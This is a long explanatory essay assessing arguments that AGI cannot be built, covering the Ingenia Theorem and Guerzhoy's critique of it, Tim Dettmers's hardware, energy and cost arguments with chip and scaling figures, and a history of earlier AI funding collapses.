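SAT is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where someone can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and so are thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and circuit design. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

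A method may also use random coin tosses. It works in randomised polynomial time if, for every input, it always finishes within a polynomial number of steps and gives the right answer with a probability of at least two-thirds. Running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer can make the chance of a mistake as small as needed. Most computer scientists doubt that coin tosses would make NP-hard problems tractable, but nobody has proved this either.

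### Dr Ingenia's problem

In the paper, an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, tries to build AGI under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes, though each one takes time. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a human might show in it. Each situation is a string of *n* binary digits, and each behaviour is a string of *m* binary digits. The examples come from a distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each pair.

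For each situation, some set *B*ₛ of the possible behaviours *B* is human-like. Dr Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the score a program would get by picking behaviours at random, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which *A* has to beat it. Her method only needs to find such a program with probability *δ*(*n*). Both *ε*(*n*) and *δ*(*n*) can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

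This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 32 of them are human-like in each situation, so random choice succeeds 3.125% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², or 0.01%, the program passes if it behaves like a human in 3.135% of situations. If *δ*(*n*) is 1/*n*, the method can fail 99 times out of 100 and still meet the standard.

Van Rooij and colleagues also make Dr Ingenia's task easier in other ways. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she knows that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the task is intractable for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who have to work with text scraped from the internet.

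Dr Ingenia cannot record what people do in every situation, because there are too many. The question "How are you?" takes up 96 binary digits in the usual encoding, and there are about 8 × 10²⁸ strings of that length. She has to find a program that generalises from the situations she has seen to the vast majority she hasn't. But their number alone doesn't make this hard, since a simple rule can cover all of them.

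### The proof, step by step

To prove that the task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction. They show that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem already known to be hard, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. They acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition.

The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a size limit *k* and samples from a distribution of strings, each labeled 0 or 1. The problem guarantees that either an efficient program of size at most *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different.

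The reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose that a learning method M solves Dr Ingenia's problem in polynomial time, whatever the distribution.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and run M on its samples, with *K* equal to *k*. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the correct behaviour. There are only two behaviours, so chance is one half.
3. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples.
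4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats one half, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

The answer is almost always right. If a perfect program exists, M must sometimes return one that beats chance. Even if M does so in only 1% of runs, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If no program of the permitted size beats chance, M cannot return one, and testing on enough fresh samples will identify any program that scored well only by luck.

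Every step takes polynomial time, so M would provide a fast randomised method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Because that problem is NP-hard, M would also provide one for every problem in NP. The paper's result, called the Ingenia Theorem, is therefore that no polynomial-time method solves Dr Ingenia's problem for every size limit and every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method.

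The assumption about NP is reasonable, and few computer scientists would reject the argument because of it. The word "every" causes much more trouble.

### Human behaviour is one distribution

Dr Ingenia wants to learn only the distribution that describes human behaviour, but step 1 supposes a method that can learn any distribution. Guerzhoy points out that the paper uses the letter *D* for both. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Step 2 would then not work, and the proof would not reach a contradiction.

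He shows the flaw by applying the proof to another task. Only the names of the variables refer to people, so anyone could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. The same steps would prove that no computer can learn to label those photographs in a reasonable time. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it well in 2012.

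Someone could insist that the network succeeded at an intractable task, though Guerzhoy considers this a remote possibility. He therefore gives an easier example: learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures with 256 shades per pixel. A program can still learn the rule from a modest number of examples because the rule is simple, yet the substitution would "prove" that this task is intractable too.

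Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that ImageNet is a narrow task, while human perception copes with an unlimited range of situations. They distinguish narrow tasks from what they call substantive capacities, such as language and perception, and say their result covers the latter. The distinction is real, but the proof doesn't use it, so it can't explain why the proof should apply to substantive capacities and not to narrow tasks.

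### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice

NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast method solves every case of it, unless every problem in NP can be solved fast. Some cases, or even most of the ones people care about, may still be easy.

SAT, for example, is easy when each of the host's conditions mentions only two people, as in "invite Ann or Bob". Leaving out Ann then forces the host to invite Bob, which may force another choice, and so on. A program can follow these chains and quickly find a guest list or show that there isn't one. Guerzhoy compares the paper's inference to declaring a particular SAT problem intractable because SAT is NP-hard, without checking whether that problem has this easy form.

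Engineers also solve many SAT problems that don't have such a simple form. Chip designers routinely use SAT programs to look for faults in circuits, and some of these problems have millions of variables. The circuits have regularities because people designed them to do something useful, and the programs can take advantage of those regularities. The same programs can get stuck on much smaller problems constructed to be difficult.

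Learning also has difficult cases, such as subset parity. For example, someone secretly chooses some of the switches in a row of 100. Each setting of the row is labelled 1 if an odd number of the chosen switches are on, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any chosen switch reverses the label, so knowing the label for one setting gives almost no clue to the label for a similar one. Neural networks trained in the usual way, by many small adjustments, do very badly when the secret set is large. *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay on this result, says that most people in machine learning have never heard of it.

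But if all the labels are correct, a program that treats the examples as simultaneous equations can find the secret set from slightly more than 100 of them. The same task can therefore be hopeless for one learner and easy for another. If some labels are wrong, nobody knows a fast method.

Human behaviour could contain problems like this, but much of it has the kind of structure that helps learners. For example, similar sentences usually call for similar replies, and a model of a chess player can ignore every illegal move. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour hard to learn, and these regularities don't prove that it is easy to learn as a whole.

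### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy describes three obstacles. The most basic is that a theorem about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it. Van Rooij and colleagues give some weight to the fact that their distributions are not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample them efficiently. But a computer can also efficiently sample strings that no human would produce. For example, it could pair each message with its cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to look random. Nobody knows how to learn such a code from examples, but people don't answer questions this way.

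A defender might reply that people can calculate hashes with instructions, a pencil and patience, so human behaviour would contain some unlearnable examples. Guerzhoy answers that such a person would write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that saw those steps might find the task much easier. If the researchers removed the steps from the data, they would be making the problem harder on purpose. In an extreme case, they could ask the learner to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. Nobody could do that, and we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from the failure.

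The remaining obstacle to the proof is inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. The network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on ImageNet detected the same small features everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs because a cat's ear looks much the same wherever it appears. No bias helps with every distribution, but the right one can make a particular distribution much easier to learn. To prove that human behaviour is intractable to learn, someone would have to show that no bias, including those nobody has thought of, makes it learnable.

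Children also pose a problem for the claim. They come to behave like humans within a couple of decades, from very little data compared with the number of situations they might face. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children don't learn it all from examples, because evolution gave them a brain suited to the task. That is surely right, but such a brain provides a very good inductive bias. Engineers may never find one as good, but the theorem gives no reason to think they can't.

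### Does anything already meet the standard?

Van Rooij and colleagues use their theorem to make a bolder prediction. They say that existing AI systems fail even the low standard they set for Dr Ingenia, and that AI will remain "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations" however much it improves.

Failing in exponentially many situations is a weaker criticism than it sounds. A program that is right in 99% of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations is still wrong in about 10²⁸ of them, and if its success rate stays the same as *n* increases, the number of errors grows exponentially. Most employers would still be very satisfied with such a program.

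The claim about the low standard is probably false. In a test called LAMBADA, a model guesses the last word of a passage from a novel, and the test's makers chose passages where people can guess the word. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got 86% right after seeing a few examples, while picking a word at random would almost never work. The situations weren't trivially small either, since a passage of several sentences takes well over a thousand bits to encode.

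Guessing words is only a small part of human behaviour, but the standard is an average over situations, so a small part may be enough. Go back to the example in which chance is 3.125% and the required margin is 0.01 percentage points. Suppose a program picks behaviours at random in 99% of situations and gets the other 1% right 80% of the time:

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.03125 ≈ 0.0389

The program scores 3.89%, which beats chance by about 77 times the required margin. Van Rooij and colleagues could object that such familiar tasks become vanishingly rare as situations grow more complex. That may be true, but they would need evidence about the situations people actually meet. A program that meets this standard could still be far from AGI. The low standard makes the theorem mathematically stronger, since even poor performance is intractable in the worst case, but it also makes the claim about real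 AI systems much easier to refute.

Like Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the theorem also does not rule out a machine that does people's work without behaving like them. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It became far stronger than any person, partly by playing moves that people would not have played.

### From "the next few decades" to "never"

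The 2024 paper says that an AI system made in the short run, "say, within the next few decades or so", is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. This is slightly weaker than saying that AGI will never be built, and the paper mainly argues against the belief that AGI is inevitable and close. It has a fair point about inevitability. Someone who says that a search is bound to succeed should be able to explain why, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that the search for AGI will succeed. But people often find things without a method that guarantees success, as mathematicians do when they find proofs.

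Even the estimate of a few decades doesn't follow from NP-hardness, which concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem and doesn't determine the amount for any particular size. For example, 1.001ⁿ grows exponentially but is only about 2.7 when *n* is 1,000. A better estimate would be based on the [hardware and energy] needed for a problem of realistic size rather than on complexity classes.

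Van Rooij has since stated the conclusion more strongly. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, an announcement of her 2026 article with Olivia Guest, Radboud University quotes her as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

In the preprint of that article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest are blunter still, writing that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. They cite the Ingenia Theorem as settled and do not mention Guerzhoy. In a footnote they allow that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", which is a large concession if much paid work consists of such tasks. They wrote in the preprint that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way, but in the journal they wrote that the systems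 "cannot realistically" do so in a reliable, domain-general way. The published claim is easier to defend, but it is no longer the kind that a theorem could establish.

### Later work on which patterns are learnable

The proof depends on a theorem by Hirahara, who has continued to study when learning is feasible. In 2025 Hirahara and Nanashima proved that an efficient form of inductive inference, the task of predicting how a sequence will continue from its earlier part, is feasible if NP is easy on average. "Easy on average" roughly means that fast methods solve all but a few rare cases. Most computer scientists doubt that this is true of NP, since standard encryption would then be breakable. But nobody has ruled it out, even assuming that the worst cases are hard.

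Another of their results needs no unproven assumption. They describe exactly which distributions of sequences an efficient method can learn to predict, in terms of how well a program can compress a sequence as it reads it. This is much closer to what a repaired proof would need, because it separates learnable distributions from unlearnable ones. Nobody has shown which kind human behaviour produces. Language models compress ordinary text very well, which suggests that at least this part of human behaviour has plenty of structure to learn.

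The size limit *K* deserves more attention than it has had in this dispute. The reduction works only because M has to return a program no larger than *k*. If M could return a larger one, that program might beat chance even when no small program does, and step 5 would give the wrong answer. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant showed in 1988 that certain simple logical rules are hard to learn if the learner has to express its answer in the same form, but easy if it may use a longer form. Developers of neural networks regularly make their models larger than the task requires, so the hardest cases in the theorem may not resemble the problem they face.

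### Whether AI systems explain the mind

Much of the 2024 paper is about psychology. Van Rooij and colleagues object to "makeism", their name for the belief that building a mind is possible and would be enough to explain how minds work. They call existing AI systems "decoys" that look like minds and mislead researchers who study them as minds.

They partly base this on the theorem, but they have better arguments that don't need it. Many different procedures can produce the same behaviour. Two programs can sort a list of names identically by different methods, and the output won't show which method each one used. A language model that gives human-like answers may likewise reach them differently from how a person would. Van Rooij and Guest add that sailors had accurate tide tables long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity causes tides. Similarly, a model could predict what people will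 say without explaining why they say it.

Other cognitive scientists see more use for AI models. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that researchers should study people in more realistic settings and build models that can handle the same tasks. It cites an experiment in which people made very different moral judgements about a runaway trolley in virtual reality than when they read about it. A theory tested only on short written stories might miss this difference, and a model that can act in a rich environment gives researchers another way to look for its cause.

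Neither side of this argument depends on AGI being impossible. Someone could build a machine that does every job and still learn little from it about how people think, just as an aircraft designer can build a jet without explaining how a sparrow flies.

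## Limits of hardware, energy and cost

Tim Dettmers's case against AGI starts from the chips and power stations that a real AI system would need, which complexity theory does not estimate. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on December 10, 2025, he accepts that more computation improves models, but argues that further improvement will soon take more resources than anyone can physically supply. A month later he disclosed that a model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text, mostly from his dictated notes.

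### From chips to "never"

His argument has six steps:

1. Computation is physical. A processor has to bring pieces of data together before it can combine them, and moving data takes time and energy.
2. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper much faster than they make moving data cheaper, so memory increasingly limits what a chip can do.
3. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from one-off features.
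4. Steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Improving GPUs used to supply that growth, and developers now have to pay for it.
5. Scaling therefore has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.
6. AGI would also have to do economically useful physical work, and the data to train robots for it cost too much to collect.

Lower precision is an example of a one-off feature. A GPU that stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32 has half as much data to move. Nvidia has gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Dettmers did some of the research on how low precision can go, and he expects further changes to bring only trade-offs.

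Step 4 is the broadest claim and has the least evidence. Dettmers points to particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have ruled out theories without showing what should replace the standard model. He adds that new ideas in a field mostly refine old ones, and that the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, is already close to physically optimal. He may be right, but a comparison with physics can't establish that.

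Step 6 contains a tension. Dettmers says that physical tasks are the largest sector of the economy, but also that robots will have little impact, because factories are already automated and most of the remaining tasks, such as unloading a dishwasher, aren't worth much. If the remaining tasks are worth little, a machine could do nearly all economically useful work without them. If they are worth a lot, as the wages of builders, nurses and plumbers suggest, companies have a reason to pay for the data needed to train robots. He is right that the data are a problem, because the text used to train LLMs already existed, whereas somebody has to record a robot's movements.

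### Moving data and doing arithmetic

Dettmers (2023), in *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning*, gives a simplified example of step 2. A GPU has to multiply two grids of 32 × 32 numbers, using Tensor Cores, which are circuits built for this purpose. Time on a chip comes in clock cycles:

200 (fetch the numbers) + 34 (pass them to the Tensor Cores) + 1 (multiply) = 235 cycles

Doubling the speed of the Tensor Cores would save half a cycle, or about 0.2%. Newer chips hide some of the delay by fetching the next block of numbers while they work on the current one. Even so, Dettmers reported that training a model the size of GPT-3 used only 45–65% of the Tensor Cores' capacity.

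The long-run figures also support him on memory. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled every 4.1 years. At those rates, computing speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and memory bandwidth about 5.4-fold.

### What it costs to halve the error

The scaling results of Kaplan and colleagues from 2020 show how severe diminishing returns could be. No model can predict text perfectly, so only the error above some floor is reducible. Suppose that the reducible error falls as computation to the power −0.05, their estimate for error as a whole. To halve it, a developer must multiply computation by *k*, where:

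*k*^(−0.05) = ½, so *k* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

If training computation quadruples every year, this takes ten years, since 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰. The next halving takes another factor of a million.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one with a floor, and their formula implies an exponent of about −0.15 when the developer balances model size and data. At that rate, halving the reducible error, the part above the floor, takes only about 90 times more computation, or a little over three years if computation quadruples every year. Both estimates fit Dettmers's rule that steady progress needs exponential resources, but the rule alone doesn't determine whether the next improvement is affordable.

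### Prediction error and useful ability

It is also unclear how much more useful a model becomes when its error in predicting text is halved. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of the steps in a task. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. At a rate of 0.5%, it will complete a 138-step task about as often. Halving the rate of fatal mistakes doubles the length of task the agent can complete, which could make an impractical agent useful. But nobody has a reliable formula for converting errors in predicting text into fatal mistakes in a task.

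Ability can also improve while prediction error stays the same. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, describes an open model with 8 billion parameters that at first solved almost no SWE-bench problems. It kept miscopying function names, so he added a search that matched each garbled name to a real one, and the model solved 7%. Ensuring that its tool commands ended properly raised this to 14%, and further changes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o then achieved. The early gains came from repairing the software around the model, without a larger model or a million times more computation.

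Giving a model more time to think can have a similar effect. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But the same essay points out that a system that beats human experts but needs $1 billion to do a day's work would not transform the economy.

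Attempts to predict an AI's abilities from its error have gone badly wrong. In *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, the sceptic uses scaling curves to estimate that an AI would need 10³⁵ operations of training to write a scientific paper reliably, about five billion times the usual estimate for GPT-4. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Some may contain errors, and the collection doesn't show how often the model fails. But the model must have been trained with fewer than 10³⁵ operations, because all the AI chips in the world could not have performed that many by then.

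### Did GPUs stop improving in 2018?

One way to check step 3 is to compare Nvidia's leading data-centre chip in 2018, the V100, with the B200, which it announced in 2024. Both have Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory, two of the one-off features on Dettmers's list, so the comparison leaves out the gains from introducing them. It uses 16-bit arithmetic for both chips, so it also leaves out the gains from 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

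| | V100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 18 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| Approximate price | $10,000 | $30,000–40,000 | 3–4 |

Peak arithmetic performance per dollar rose by a factor of 4.5 to 6, and performance per watt by a factor of about 5.4. The claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 is therefore wrong for peak arithmetic. It is closer to the truth for memory, where bandwidth per dollar only doubled or tripled.

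These gains are slower than the chip industry once managed, and buyers paid for some of them through higher prices and power bills. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) contrasts this with the late twentieth century, when ordinary processors improved without such costs. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of machine-learning GPUs doubles every 2.1 years over the long run. The two chips in the table imply a doubling time of about three years.

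Dettmers made an exception for high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging, the only important hardware improvements he still expected. This is a large exception, because he considers memory the main bottleneck. HotHardware reported that Nvidia began shipping its next platform, Vera Rubin, in August 2026. Nvidia lists each Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, 2.75 times that of the B200.

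A limit may still be close for this type of chip. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models what happens if transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. It predicts that performance will plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, already reaches about 0.67 × 10¹⁴, which leaves room for a 1.5- to 15-fold improvement. That is not much, but chips can get cheaper without getting faster. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so strong competition could cut prices a great deal without any technical advance.

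### Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered Dettmers within a week. Besides his university post, he works at Together AI, which sells AI computing. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that finished models often use below 10% when answering users.

Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give five times as much computation from the same chips, but no real system reaches 100%. The 45–65% that Dettmers reported for older models is a more realistic target and would give about two to three times as much. Even a fivefold gain equals only 14 months of growth if computation quadruples each year, and with the 2020 exponent it would lower error by about 8%. It would also be another one-off gain, the kind Dettmers says is running out.

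The figure for answering users is easy to misread because generating text usually depends on memory speed. A chip can be working as fast as its memory allows and still use little of its capacity for arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* recommends measuring the share of memory bandwidth in use instead. Better software can still greatly increase output. On one AMD chip, a DeepSeek model's output per GPU rose by a factor of 110.5 in 26 days. The software was presumably very poor at the start, so a gain that large is unlikely to recur every month.

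Fu also wants engineers to design models and chips to suit each other. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, agrees in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* and claims that several twofold gains from such work can multiply to a hundredfold gain. He cites DeepSeek, which shaped parts of its model to fit Nvidia's Hopper chips.

Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Companies trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and the effects of clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had yet to appear. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, expected Google's new chips to allow models ten times larger by about the end of 2026. The companies don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't easily check this. If Fu is right about the lag, progress in 2026 reflects hardware that companies ordered before Dettmers wrote, and a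 slowdown in chips would affect models only later.

### Where the extra computation came from

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Better chips explain only a small part of this, because their performance grows about 1.4-fold a year (doubling every 2.1 years). Most of the rest came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

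This contradicts Dettmers's claim in step 4 that developers used to get steady improvement for roughly linear costs. Their costs were already growing exponentially. That growth also supports a better argument than the one he made, because no company can multiply its spending by 2.4 every year for long. Once spending levels off, only better chips will add computation. A tenfold increase would then take seven years, compared with about 20 months at fourfold annual growth.

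Better algorithms would still help. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Multiplying the two trends gives:

1.4 (chips) × 2.8 (algorithms) ≈ 3.9 times more effective computation a year, for the same money

That would almost offset the end of growth in spending, but it is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computation to find and test better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the measured gains appear only at large scale, so they might shrink if scaling stopped.

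Dettmers notes that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two small Chinese companies, built models nearly as good as the best with far fewer resources, and he concludes that expensive data centres could become a liability for their owners. But if small companies can do this, cost is a weaker barrier to AGI than his title implies. Catching up is easier than going first, though, and neither company has shown that it could lead the field on a small budget.

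Data may run short before chips do. Many recent models are sparse, meaning each token uses only a fraction of the parameters. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, reports that a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token needs about six times as much text per active parameter as an ordinary model. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3, which is not sparse, so a sparse model with a trillion active parameters would need roughly 240 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text.

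### Power

Limits on electricity haven't stopped AI from scaling yet. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* judged that sites of one to five gigawatts were feasible by 2030, so the industry is roughly on schedule. The same study concluded that power, chips and data would together allow a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, three years after the end of Dettmers's window.

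There is limited room for growth beyond that. The United States generates about 490 gigawatts on average, so a single 100-gigawatt cluster, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner envisaged, would take a fifth of the country's supply. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects that such a cluster would require changing the entire world economy, because every component needs its own mines, factories and permits. The cluster would need about 100 times the power of Colossus 2. If the power of the largest site doubled every year, it would reach 100 gigawatts in less than seven years. Dettmers is right that this exponential growth has to end, but the figures suggest that it is more likely to end in the early 2030s than in 2026 or 2027.

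### Has the window closed?

Dettmers's shorter window ends in December 2026 and his longer one in December 2027, so neither had ended by October 2026. We can still check whether progress had begun to fade by then. Dettmers found the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive, and he had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is slightly faster than the trend since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, so these scores show no sign of a plateau.

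They don't refute Dettmers's general rule, however. His rule is that exponential growth in resources produces linear progress, and the index fits it if computation kept growing exponentially while the score rose by about the same number of points each year. The real test will come when resources grow more slowly. The index also can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better algorithms or longer thinking, and it covers no physical work. So the result counts against the suggestion that AI had already reached a plateau, but it is weak evidence about whether scaling will end on Dettmers's schedule.

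### Must a machine match the brain's computation?

Dettmers had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 with a different argument. He estimated that running the brain's algorithms would take at least 10²¹ operations per second, and thought a technological singularity (runaway progress driven by machines) was unlikely this century.

Critics replied that a machine need not copy the brain's computation. The brain had to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch when a better method existed. A programmer can sometimes get the same result with far fewer steps. The cost of simulating a brain is therefore at most an upper limit on the cost of intelligence, but showing that AGI is unaffordable requires a lower limit.

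Estimates of the brain's computation also differ enormously. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance at its tasks. A single B200 exceeds this on paper. Dettmers's figure is a million times higher, but a data centre the size of Colossus 2 would come close to it. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 946 megawatts would run some 470,000 B200s:

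470,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10²¹ operations per second

The chips alone would cost around $16 billion, an absurd price for the equivalent of one worker. By Carlsmith's estimate, one chip costing $30,000 to $40,000 could do the same job. Neither estimate is evidence that anyone knows how to write the program, but affordability depends far more on which one is right than on another two years of GPU progress.

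The newer essay has a related weakness. Dettmers argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support larger brains for both herself and her baby. A data centre has no such limit, although its chips have to exchange data over longer distances as it grows.

The brain also shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on very little energy. A reply to *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, an earlier argument about cost, puts the energy needed to train a highly intelligent person at no more than 3 megawatt-hours. Colossus 2 could use that much in about 11 seconds. The comparison favors the brain, since it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped it. Dettmers could also answer that silicon may never be as efficient as living tissue, but people may one day build computers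 from something else.

### If scaling stops

A plateau would end one way of making progress, but someone could still find a better one in 2040 or 2090. The same reply points out that the constants and exponents in scaling laws improve as researchers learn more, and that a small change in the exponent can matter a great deal. If it went from −0.05 to −0.06, halving the reducible error would take about 104,000 times more computation, a tenth of what it takes at −0.05.

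Slow progress in hardware would also add up. If performance per dollar improved by only 10% a year, it would be almost 14,000 times higher after a century. Dettmers argues that neither chips nor algorithms can improve much more, but his evidence concerns transformers and silicon GPUs over the next few years.

A long plateau could still make AGI less likely. Investors might leave, laboratories might close, and students might choose other subjects, so fewer people would be looking for the missing idea.

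## Earlier predictions that interest in human-level AI would die out

Investors and governments have lost patience with AI before, and some observers concluded that the search for human-level AI was ending. Commentators said roughly this in 1994, 2006, 2018 and 2021, all before companies began the largest effort yet to build such a machine.

### Two collapses in funding

The first well-known collapse began in Britain. In 1972 the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field, and it published his report the following year. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of research into how brains function. He opposed funding the ambitious work meant to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence. British support for AI then dwindled, and large sums did not return until 1983, when the government launched a £350 million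 computing programme in response to a Japanese one.

The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted a reason to withdraw funding from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. He thinks it is unclear whether the report caused cuts anywhere else. In the United States, Congress had separately told the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), to fund only work with a direct military use. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world, mostly at two universities, so a change in its rules could do a lot of damage. In 1974 it cancelled a $3-million-a-year speech recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon, whose program could follow spoken English only if the words came in a particular order.

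But more people took up AI during these years. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978. Joining a society takes little commitment, and many of the new members probably had no plans to build a thinking machine. Still, Haigh's figures are evidence against the idea that researchers lost interest when their sponsors did.

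The second collapse, in the late 1980s, was much broader. Companies had rushed to buy expert systems, and in 1983 DARPA began a programme called Strategic Computing, promising Congress self-driving military vehicles. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the vehicles failed, the start-ups closed and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that by the end of the decade events were following McDermott's worst case. DARPA gave up on its vehicle at the end of 1987, the year the market for specialised AI computers collapsed.

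Even the expert systems that worked were expensive to maintain. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into lists of parts, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few other companies could afford to hire that many new experts to maintain a product that was supposed to replace scarce ones.

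By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language texts less than a third as often as at its peak. But McDermott's joke about names turned out to matter, because textbooks of the 1980s defined AI as the manipulation of symbols by rules, so people who worked on neural networks called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Measuring interest by counting mentions of AI would have missed the research that later led to LLMs.

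### A new name for the old goal

Researchers had been narrowing their aims since the 1970s. According to American Heritage (2001), nobody could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does, so people turned to vision, mobile robots, or programs for specialities such as medical diagnosis. This made sense for individual researchers, because they can measure progress on recognising faces and publish it within a year, whereas a partly built general intelligence may not do anything worth publishing.

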